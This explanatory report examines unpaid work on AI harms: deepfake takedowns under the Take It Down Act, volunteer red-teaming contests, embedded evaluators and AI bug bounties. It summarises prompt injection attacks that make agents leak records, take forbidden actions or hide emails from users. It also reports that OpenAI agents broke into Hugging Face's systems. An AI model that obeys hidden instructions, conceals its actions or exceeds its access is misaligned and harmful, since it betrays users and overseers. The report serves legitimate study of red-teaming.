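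This restriction has a sensible purpose, since a stranger often can't know whether an adult agreed to have a picture published. It makes it somewhat harder for organised groups to use the Act for harassment. But it also means that victims can't leave the job to well-meaning strangers.

### The Take It Down Act since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rules. Platforms must take down an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Shortly before the compliance deadline, the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and Reddit. In its guidance, the FTC (2026) also tells platforms to make requests easy to track, for example by numbering them. A violation can cost up to $53,088.

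Most large platforms had a reporting form ready before the deadline. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the preceding week and found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. X had added a reporting option that mentioned the Act. But some forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have on every site where her picture appears. A review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results.

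A platform can have a reporting form that doesn't work, as the audit of X showed. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders can't calculate how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) advised people to complain to the agency if a platform had neither removed the image nor answered them in time. Repeating the 2024 audit now could test whether the new law has made nudity reports as effective as copyright reports already were.

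The Act has had a more visible effect on people who make and share the images, because it also created criminal penalties. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison. His crimes included threats of violence and real sexual images as well as AI-generated ones, so the sentence doesn't show what someone would get for a deepfake alone.

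The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It objected that the companies seemed to have no process for victims to request removal. A company could add one and keep producing the images, so even here the rules leave much of the work to victims.

The Act doesn't fit either of the two big episodes on X very well. X took down the best-known Swift post after about 17 hours, well inside the 48-hour limit, but it had already drawn tens of millions of views. In the Grok case, every woman would have had to submit her own request, and many of the bikini pictures probably wouldn't have qualified because the Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct. The Act would do most for victims whose pictures might otherwise stay online for months or years, which is a common situation.

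Fast deadlines can also lead to wrongful removals. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", because they risk large fines for leaving an image up but have legal protection if they remove the wrong one in good faith. She worries about false requests aimed at trans people, sex workers and political speech. She also expects uneven enforcement, with X facing few consequences because it is close to the Trump administration. Without published figures, it is hard to establish how often either problem occurs.

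### Victims without fans

A victim with no following usually has to start by finding the images. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that she may come across them in a casual search, or hear about them from a friend or a stranger. If the abuse continues, she may pay a service to scan the web or hire a lawyer. She then has to work out how to contact each site, and some have no contact address.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had been through this, including the reporting stage, for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. They found the platforms' processes hostile, opaque and ineffective. The forms often forced a complicated history of abuse into a few narrow categories, and the platforms responded inconsistently. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these experiences are, but they fit both the audit and Matilda's "hit and miss" reports.

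Software can do some of the searching. StopNCII, a free service for adults, turns an image into a "hash", a short code that identifies it. Participating platforms can then check new uploads against the code and block matches. NCMEC's *Take It Down* service, which shares the Act's name, helps with sexual images taken before the person turned 18. Meta also uses hashes to find copies of images it has already identified.

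These tools save a victim from reporting the same file repeatedly, which was the problem with duplicates on X. But somebody has to find the first copy, and an abuser may evade the match by editing the picture. A new deepfake made from the same photo of her face would need a new hash. Many images also circulate in private groups that neither the victim nor a helpful stranger can see.

Under the Act, the same people still do most of this work. Li told Hindi that survivors still have to search for images of their own abuse, document them, report them and check whether anything happened, then start again when the images appear on another site. Calling these survivors volunteers is misleading, partly because they can't easily share the searching with 79 other people or leave when it becomes too much, as a fan in the chat can.

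## What do volunteer red-teamers find, and who uses it?

Volunteer red-teamers look for faults in AI models before anyone gets hurt, whereas a fan who reports a deepfake is responding to harm that has already happened. At three of the largest public red-teaming events since 2023, volunteers produced more than 70,000 successful attacks, but it is hard to trace any particular fix to their work.

### From the queue to the dataset

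Eight companies let outsiders attack their models in the Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. They were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence as organisers and credits Scale AI with building the testing platform.

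The organisers mostly took whoever turned up. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, defame somebody, and do something harmful in another language that it refused to do in English.

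OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the scoring as "jeopardy-style", meaning that volunteers picked tasks from a board and collected points. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. Several of the misinformation tasks accepted only falsehoods that a grader could check against Wikipedia. This must have made grading much quicker, but it also steered volunteers towards facts already written down and away from harms that take local or personal knowledge to recognise.

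The three highest scorers in the DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge each won a graphics card worth $4,500. The organisers shared the resulting data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*).

### What the 2023 volunteers found

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, including the models' replies, so each person wrote about 37 messages on average. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702 of them, or 42%. The organisers' slides give 45.39%, which would be right if graders hadn't yet graded about 430 of the submissions.

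Neither percentage measures how often the models fail. Volunteers tried repeatedly and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the percentages mostly reflect how well they judged their own success. An accepted submission also doesn't necessarily show harm. A chatbot that makes an arithmetic mistake has failed the "bad math" task, but few users would call that a safety problem. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* similarly says that stories of AI misbehaviour in general rarely establish how common a problem is or whether the tool was simply working as intended.

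Gillespie and colleagues write that it is unclear how many of the issues found through red-teaming have led to a fix. The DEF CON data can't settle this because the companies were constantly changing their chatbots for other reasons. Even if a failure from August 2023 had disappeared by December, nobody outside the company could say why.

The event may have mattered more to policymakers. Arati Prabhakar, then head of the White House science office, spent an hour trying the tasks and talking to students. Two months later, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the riskiest models to share the results of their own red-teaming with the government. President Trump has since rescinded the order, but Gillespie and colleagues cite it as a sign of how quickly officials came to treat red-teaming as an assurance of safety.

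### Written flaw reports in 2024

*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the following year's event "less flashy and more procedural". The 495 hackers examined one model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, instead of collecting single prompts that tripped up any of eight chatbots. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by one of the winners, says the aim was to find major flaws. The grand prize went to the best single submission.

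A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and decided on changes to OLMo's documentation. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that the panel paid cash to participants who demonstrated that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards.

The 2024 event linked findings to responses much more clearly, because the people who validated a report could act on it. But the response was a change to OLMo's documentation. A warning there helps a programmer who is deciding whether to build on the model, but it doesn't make the model less likely to fail.

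### Open contests since 2025

Later contests have been longer and targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A chatbot that goes wrong can only produce bad text, but an agent can also send money or delete files. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest of these contests on its website.

Its Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the model acted as a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and contestants had to make it disclose someone else's records. An AI system judged each submission quickly, and experts from the institute reviewed appeals.

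*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed repeatedly. It gives success rates per user session rather than per attempt. Contestants obtained confidential information in 17.1% of sessions, got agents to take forbidden actions in 15.9%, and got them to produce prohibited content in 8.9%. They succeeded far more often when they hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a log file, than when they typed to it directly (27.1% compared with 5.7%).

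A second contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, therefore focused on hidden instructions. In late 2025, 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian et al. counted 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using general tools were more vulnerable (4.82%) than coding agents (2.51%).

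| | DEF CON 2023 | Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | 2½ days | 30 days | 3 weeks |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 2,702 | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards, worth $13,500 | $171,800 | $40,000 |

These rates probably overstate the danger from any single attack in ordinary use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But a real attacker can try again. At a success rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 200 malicious emails to agents should expect about one to work. Successes rose roughly in line with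 attempts throughout the contest, so the volunteers showed no sign of running out of faults to find.

Gray Swan held five more rounds of the arena between the start of 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is co-sponsoring a new three-week contest, with large prizes, in which participants attack agent software that customers already use. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

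### What the prizes come to per hour

The prize pools in both Gray Swan contests averaged about $86 per participant, with $171,800 for 2,000 people in one and $40,000 for 464 in the other.

The hourly rate depends on how long an attempt takes, which was not reported for either contest. Suppose writing an attack, sending it and reading the reply takes one minute on average. The 1.8 million attempts in the first contest would then have taken 30,000 hours, or 15 hours per person, and the prizes would come to $5.73 an hour. The 271,588 attempts in the second would have taken about 4,500 hours, at $8.84 an hour. If an attempt takes two minutes, both rates halve. Some contestants may have pasted the same text into many models within seconds, but others presumably spent hours planning without sending anything.

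Few contestants would have earned close to these averages, because the prizes went to those who led the rankings or broke a model first. A typical contestant may well have earned nothing. The work was cheap for the sponsors, at $2.77 in prize money per successful attack in the first contest and $4.63 in the second, excluding the cost of running the platform.

### Who gets the attacks

After the second contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, all of which had failed against every closed model.

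It makes sense not to publish thousands of working attacks, but the rule also keeps useful information from developers. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Anthropic received those attacks, but a rival whose model was much more vulnerable to them did not. The rival could still ask Gray Swan to run the full test set on its model.

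That test set contains 2,679 successful attacks. It may be the most useful thing the volunteers produced, because anyone with access can rerun it on a later model. When the team did so, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This is progress, but the results aren't evidence that the contest caused it. Google had other reasons to make the new model harder to attack, and the two models differ in many ways besides their defences.

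Developers do at least use the contests to measure their models. In Beam's technical report, Reflection describes the arena as one of its tests for prompt injection. A low score reveals a problem to the developer and gives customers a reason to ask about it, but the developer still decides whether and how to respond.

### Is it labour, learning or theatre?

Gillespie and colleagues think discussion of red-teaming focuses too much on the models and too little on the people who test them. They point out that "red-teaming" is usually a verb, which makes it easy to forget that somebody has to do it. Their essay draws on their earlier research rather than a new study of red-teamers, and all four work for Microsoft, which took part in the 2023 event. They also worry about asking people from marginalised groups to act out their own mistreatment so that a company can improve its product. Volunteers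 might accept this if they trusted the company to act on their findings, but it can easily become exploitative. Unpaid artists who tested OpenAI's video model Sora made a related complaint in 2024.

The work can also be distressing. A red-teamer testing whether a model would help a child abuser or a racist harasser has to think like one, and has to read the harmful output when the attempt succeeds. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code, and point to the post-traumatic stress that content moderators have suffered. They concede that there is little research on red-teamers themselves. The risk surely varies a great deal, since spending 50 minutes coaxing a chatbot into bad arithmetic is very different from spending a month trying to make it produce abuse.

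The 2023 organisers had therapists on call and took it as a sign that the event was safe when nobody used them. Gillespie and colleagues note that this inference is weak because people may avoid asking for help even when they need it. A volunteer at a hacker convention might be especially reluctant to leave the table and ask for a therapist.

They also ask whose values determine what counts as a failure. In 2023, the organisers linked each of the 21 tasks to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Gray Swan designed the scenarios for its second contest with the UK institute and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Volunteers in both cases had little say in what counted as a failure, though they could choose how to break a model. The 2024 format gave participants more say, since they could argue that OLMo's documentation had missed a hazard.

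Some critics call red-teaming "security theater", a performance that reassures the public while companies release risky products anyway. The 2023 event is the most open to this criticism, because eight companies gained good publicity and the published totals don't show what any of them fixed. The later contests are unlikely to be just a performance, because they publish rankings of named models with their failure rates. Those results embarrass some of the companies that took part, and customers can act on them even if a developer doesn't.

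The organisers argue that public events offer breadth, learning and independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, told CyberScoop that they were trying to tackle "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings". She has also argued that testing for problems involving race, gender or class requires people with different backgrounds, because a company's own engineers are likely to miss some of these problems.

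This is a good argument for inviting a wide range of people, but the 2023 volunteers spent most of their time on other tasks. They had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, more than on any other task, and 1,668 about bad arithmetic. Only 414 concerned differences between languages, and 191 concerned models that overcorrect for bias against a minority. Another 1,493 concerned stereotypes or claims that some groups are worth less. People competing for points under a time limit naturally choose tasks that look like puzzles. Organisers who want breadth would probably have to assign tasks or award more points for the neglected ones.

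The Gray Swan data suggest that an open invitation is also useful for finding skilled people who might never apply for a job at an AI company. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the second contest. One of them wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Most participants' attempts add little, so the advertised size of a crowd can be a misleading measure of its contribution.

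Learning is harder to assess because the DEF CON slides record how many students attended but not what they learned. The case for volunteers' independence is stronger. Employees who test their own company's model may be unable to discuss their findings publicly, partly because of non-disclosure agreements, while most volunteers have no job at the company to lose. Still, the developers control access to the models, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper that ranks their models against competitors'. Gray Swan reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from contestants and using automatic checks to decide most results.

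### What professional evaluators can see

Even the best volunteers normally see only what an attacker or a customer would see. Until recently, the same was true of many professional evaluators, who often tested a model shortly before its release. A few of them began to see more than that in late 2026.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

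OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these organisations may examine source code, training data, the systems that monitor a model's behaviour, and versions of the model saved at different stages of training. They may also talk to the engineers responsible. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

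| | Contest volunteers | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Mostly finished models, in simulated settings | Models during training and internal use, with some of the company's data and code |
| Whom they can question | Usually nobody at the developer | Some of its staff |
| Time | 50 minutes to a month | Six weeks to four months in two of OpenAI's pilots |
| Number of people | Hundreds or thousands | Often about six |
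| What the public sees | Totals and a few of the attacks | Written reports, after any redactions |
| Pay | Nothing, or a prize | A salary |

The difference in access matters because some failures happen before there is a finished model to attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning seems right. It applies equally to public contests, since more volunteers would not have helped if none of them could reach the model.

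Professional evaluators also face limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), objecting that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

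Under Apollo's terms, for example, it can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

This problem has already come up in METR's first results from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement. The volunteers' contests cover much less of what a company does, but anyone can read how often each named model failed.

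## Who gets paid for reporting flaws in AI systems?

Bug bounties are standing offers, unlike red-teaming contests, which end after a few weeks. AI developers usually pay the first person to report a flaw that the company can reproduce, considers serious and knows how to fix. These conditions favour conventional security bugs over harmful chatbot answers, and they leave a lot of good-faith work unpaid.

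### From scope to disclosure

A bug bounty hunter starts with the programme's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify for payment. Misreading it wastes all the work that follows. Anthropic's public programme, which runs on the bounty platform HackerOne, covers the company's infrastructure and code. Someone who gets Claude to produce harmful text can email the company about it, but the rules Anthropic published in May 2026 exclude such reports from the bounty.

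The hunter then submits a report with steps for repeating the attack, and staff at the company or the platform try to reproduce it. This is harder with AI than with ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. OpenAI (2026) requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works on four tries out of ten therefore fails the test, even though a criminal who sent it to thousands of people could succeed against many of them.

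Someone who reports a genuine, reproducible flaw can still earn nothing, because Anthropic pays only for the first report. It also pays just one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. Reports may go unpaid, too, if the company is already repairing the problem. In May, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of such flaws but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates.

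The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $30,000 for a critical code-injection flaw with a high-quality report, $10,000 for the same flaw with a poor report, and nothing for a low-severity one.

Microsoft makes the final decision on each report and allows one request for a re-review, within 30 days of the decision. Its terms also give it a permanent, royalty-free licence to use anything a bug hunter submits, with no guarantee of payment or credit, so it can use reports it declined to pay for.

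Anthropic asks bounty hunters not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. Microsoft requires them to keep a flaw secret until it has fixed it, and to withhold details that would help attackers for another 30 days. A hunter who gives Microsoft a deadline for the fix loses the bounty.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users until it is fixed, but a disclosure deadline is one of the few ways an outsider can get a company to fix it faster. Anthropic sets such deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software. In 2027 it will shorten its deadline for serious bugs to 30 days because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The same reasoning applies to flaws in AI companies' own products.

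### A rejected report that later earned $2,000

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how a valid report can be rejected more than once. Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what looked like another person's medical records. Reviewers marked his first report "not reproducible" and a follow-up as a duplicate. He filed a third report. OpenAI then reopened the case after a wider internal review had confirmed a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the fault critical, fixed it and paid him $2,000.

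This is Uzonyi's own account, and it is inconsistent. He writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the records were real, but later writes that it did not. His point about triage holds either way, because a chatbot can invent a convincing medical record. Neither an outsider nor a reviewer who merely repeats the prompt can tell a leak from a fabrication, so someone has to check the company's logs. Uzonyi suggests doing this before closing any report that seems to contain a stranger's data, which seems sensible, though staff would spend time on many false alarms.

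### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 for security flaws, and added a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The newer programme accepts problems that could cause harm but aren't conventional security flaws. Its three main categories are agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions and bans. The last two categories protect OpenAI at least as much as the public.

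OpenAI's bug bounty programme for safety risks pays up to $7,500 for reporting a severe and consistently reproducible problem with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Participants may attack only their own test accounts. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It also excludes other ways around the content policy, unless the participant can demonstrate actual harm. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the programme's categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

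OpenAI's security programme pays far more. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

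That is 23 times the top safety reward. The $30,000 for a critical flaw, which is four times the top safety reward, is probably a fairer comparison because very few people will ever find an exceptional flaw. OpenAI also applied the new rates to bounties from the previous 30 days, but this didn't cover Uzonyi, who had received his $2,000 by July.

OpenAI has offered more than $7,500 for some safety flaws. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. But people had to apply to take part, and OpenAI chose the type of harm in advance. A volunteer who notices a different kind of harm, such as a chatbot encouraging an eating disorder, has no comparable offer.

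### Are safety failures too vague to price?

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had left problems with its models' behaviour out of the original bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish between a security flaw, which is a loophole that needs closing, and the potential for abuse, which is often inherent in a useful feature.

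A programmer can often repair a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, and can then check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak, however, may have thousands of variants, and blocking them can also block harmless requests. In 2026, Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters for its model Claude Fable 5 to be more cautious than those of earlier models, knowing that they would refuse more legitimate work.

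Some safety failures can be defined precisely, which weakens the claim that they are hard to define. The GPT-5 campaign defined success as ten answers from one prompt. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that only finds a flaw every ordinary scanner already detects adds nothing and scores 0.

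Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for these jailbreaks in July 2026, though its announcement mentions no reward. A scale like this would be harder to write for bias or bad medical advice, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

The remaining reason, that these flaws are hard to fix, explains why a company might pay less for reports of them, but not why it should pay nothing. A developer can use a warning long before it has a fix. For example, it could restrict a feature or tell its customers. OpenAI's condition that a safety problem must have clear remedial steps also makes finders less likely to be paid for more fundamental problems, which is odd.

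Competition from criminals may also explain the gap. Criminals will pay for a way into a company's servers, so a bounty has to be large enough to attract hunters who could sell to them instead. Few criminals would pay for evidence that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, so companies have less reason to offer large bounties for it.

### How the developers' terms compare

| Programme | What qualifies | Top published reward | Who can enter |
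|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | The rules state no maximum | Anyone eligible |
| Google, AI bounty | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, or steal sensitive data, among others | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone eligible |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws in the consumer version | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Anyone eligible aged 14 or over |
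| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacks, proprietary leaks, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone eligible |
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone eligible |
| xAI | Security flaws | $20,000 | Anyone eligible |

Google pays less for attacks on minor products, and at most $10,000 for stealing data from those in the lowest tier. The figures for Google come from SecurityWeek and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

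xAI directs anyone with a jailbreak or a prompt injection to a safety mailbox instead of the bounty. Its terms carried an expiry date of June 2026, but in July the company was still sending people to the same HackerOne programme, according to traeai's *Reach out to our engineers on X* (2026).

Microsoft, like OpenAI, seems to favor conventional flaws. It pays at most $8,000 for flaws in its two AI-specific categories, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure", but up to $30,000 for code injection. It typically pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker or for problems with the content of Copilot's answers. Some types of ordinary web flaw also have an $8,000 maximum, so the difference may partly reflect how much damage Microsoft expects from each type.

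Some of the better offers are open only by invitation. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system, starting with researchers from an earlier programme. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for the business version of Copilot for participants in a live hacking event. GitHub, the code-hosting site, split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes save reviewers' time, but newcomers with no track record have to start in the public ones.

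People who find flaws may not receive the bounty themselves. Microsoft pays the bounties of public-sector employees, including those in education, to their employers. A lecturer at a state university who finds a flaw at the weekend would therefore receive the money only if the university passed it on. Microsoft's terms limit damages for claims against the company to $100, and xAI's limit them to $200.

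### What a report is worth

A hunter's expected pay is the chance that the company accepts the report, multiplied by the reward, minus the costs. Because the report has to pass every step, the chance of acceptance is the product of the chances of passing each one.

Suppose a hobbyist spends 30 hours on one attack. Every number below is an assumption, though the reward matches what Uzonyi received.

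| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| The flaw is in scope | 80% |
| If so, the company can reproduce it | 60% |
| If so, nobody reported it earlier | 70% |
| If so, the company thinks it serious enough to pay for | 75% |
| Reward | $2,000 |
| Subscriptions and fees for using the model | $60 |

The chance of payment is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 25%. The expected reward is therefore $504, or $444 after costs, which works out to $14.80 an hour. However, about three in four such reports would earn nothing. After five reports and 150 hours of work, the hobbyist would still have a 23% chance of having earned nothing.

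The hourly figure is very sensitive to duplicate reports. It drops to $6.40 if AI tools help more people find the same flaws and the chance of being first falls from 70% to 35%. Hunters also compete with the companies. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws, and the company announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join them. Hobbyists probably can't sell any flaw that these teams find first.

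A large top prize doesn't necessarily help. A 2% chance of $30,000 is worth $600 before costs, only slightly more than the report above. The hunter would also fail 49 times out of 50, which may be fine as a hobby for someone with a salary but not for someone who needs the money for rent.

Restrictions on AI tools may be a further obstacle. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in July 2026, it expected the model's filters to block bug bounty work, along with other hacking, until the company had a better way to identify trustworthy users.

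### How the money is spread

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000 because the number of recipients grew much faster than the total paid. Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 people in 2024, an average of about $18,000. Google's figures cover all its products, and it had paid only a little over $430,000 for AI flaws when it launched its AI bounty.

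These averages are a poor guide to what a typical hunter earns. They exclude everyone who submitted reports and earned nothing, and a few large awards can raise them a lot. Microsoft, for example, pays up to $250,000 for a single flaw. The average per report might be a better guide. At Microsoft's 2026 hacking event, researchers submitted nearly 700 reports and collected $2.3 million, or about $3,300 per report, including any that failed. But these were specialists working alongside Microsoft's engineers, so a hobbyist should expect less.

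Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of February 2025 is one of the few cases with figures for both entrants and winners. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of $162 per participant, but nearly all participants received nothing. Ordinary bounties may distribute money more evenly because they have no fixed number of prizes.

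### The legal risk to unpaid testers

Testing a system without permission can get someone banned or sued, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. A professional tester usually has a contract and an employer's lawyers, whereas a hobbyist relies on a safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to punish good-faith testing.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty policy, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention account bans. It is also unclear whether the promise covers people who test for jailbreaks, since the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email.

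Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader version in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI developers to make a legal commitment not to sue good-faith researchers and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for the research. The second matters because a researcher who loses access can't finish the work, even if no one sues.

HackerOne introduced a standard promise of this kind, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, take no legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, according to HackerOne (2026). They also agree to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and Anthropic used its own wording instead in its May 2026 policy.

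Even a generous safe harbor covers only the systems that the company owns or controls. GitHub warns in its own safe harbor, "We cannot bind any third party". This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for ordinary websites, because an agent may read a user's email at one company and book a flight through another. OpenAI's safety programme requires anyone who tests such connections to also obey the other companies' terms, so a hobbyist may need to read several contracts before trying an attack.

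A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. Gray Swan's second contest showed that successful attacks on one company's model often work on others, so a report to one developer could help several.

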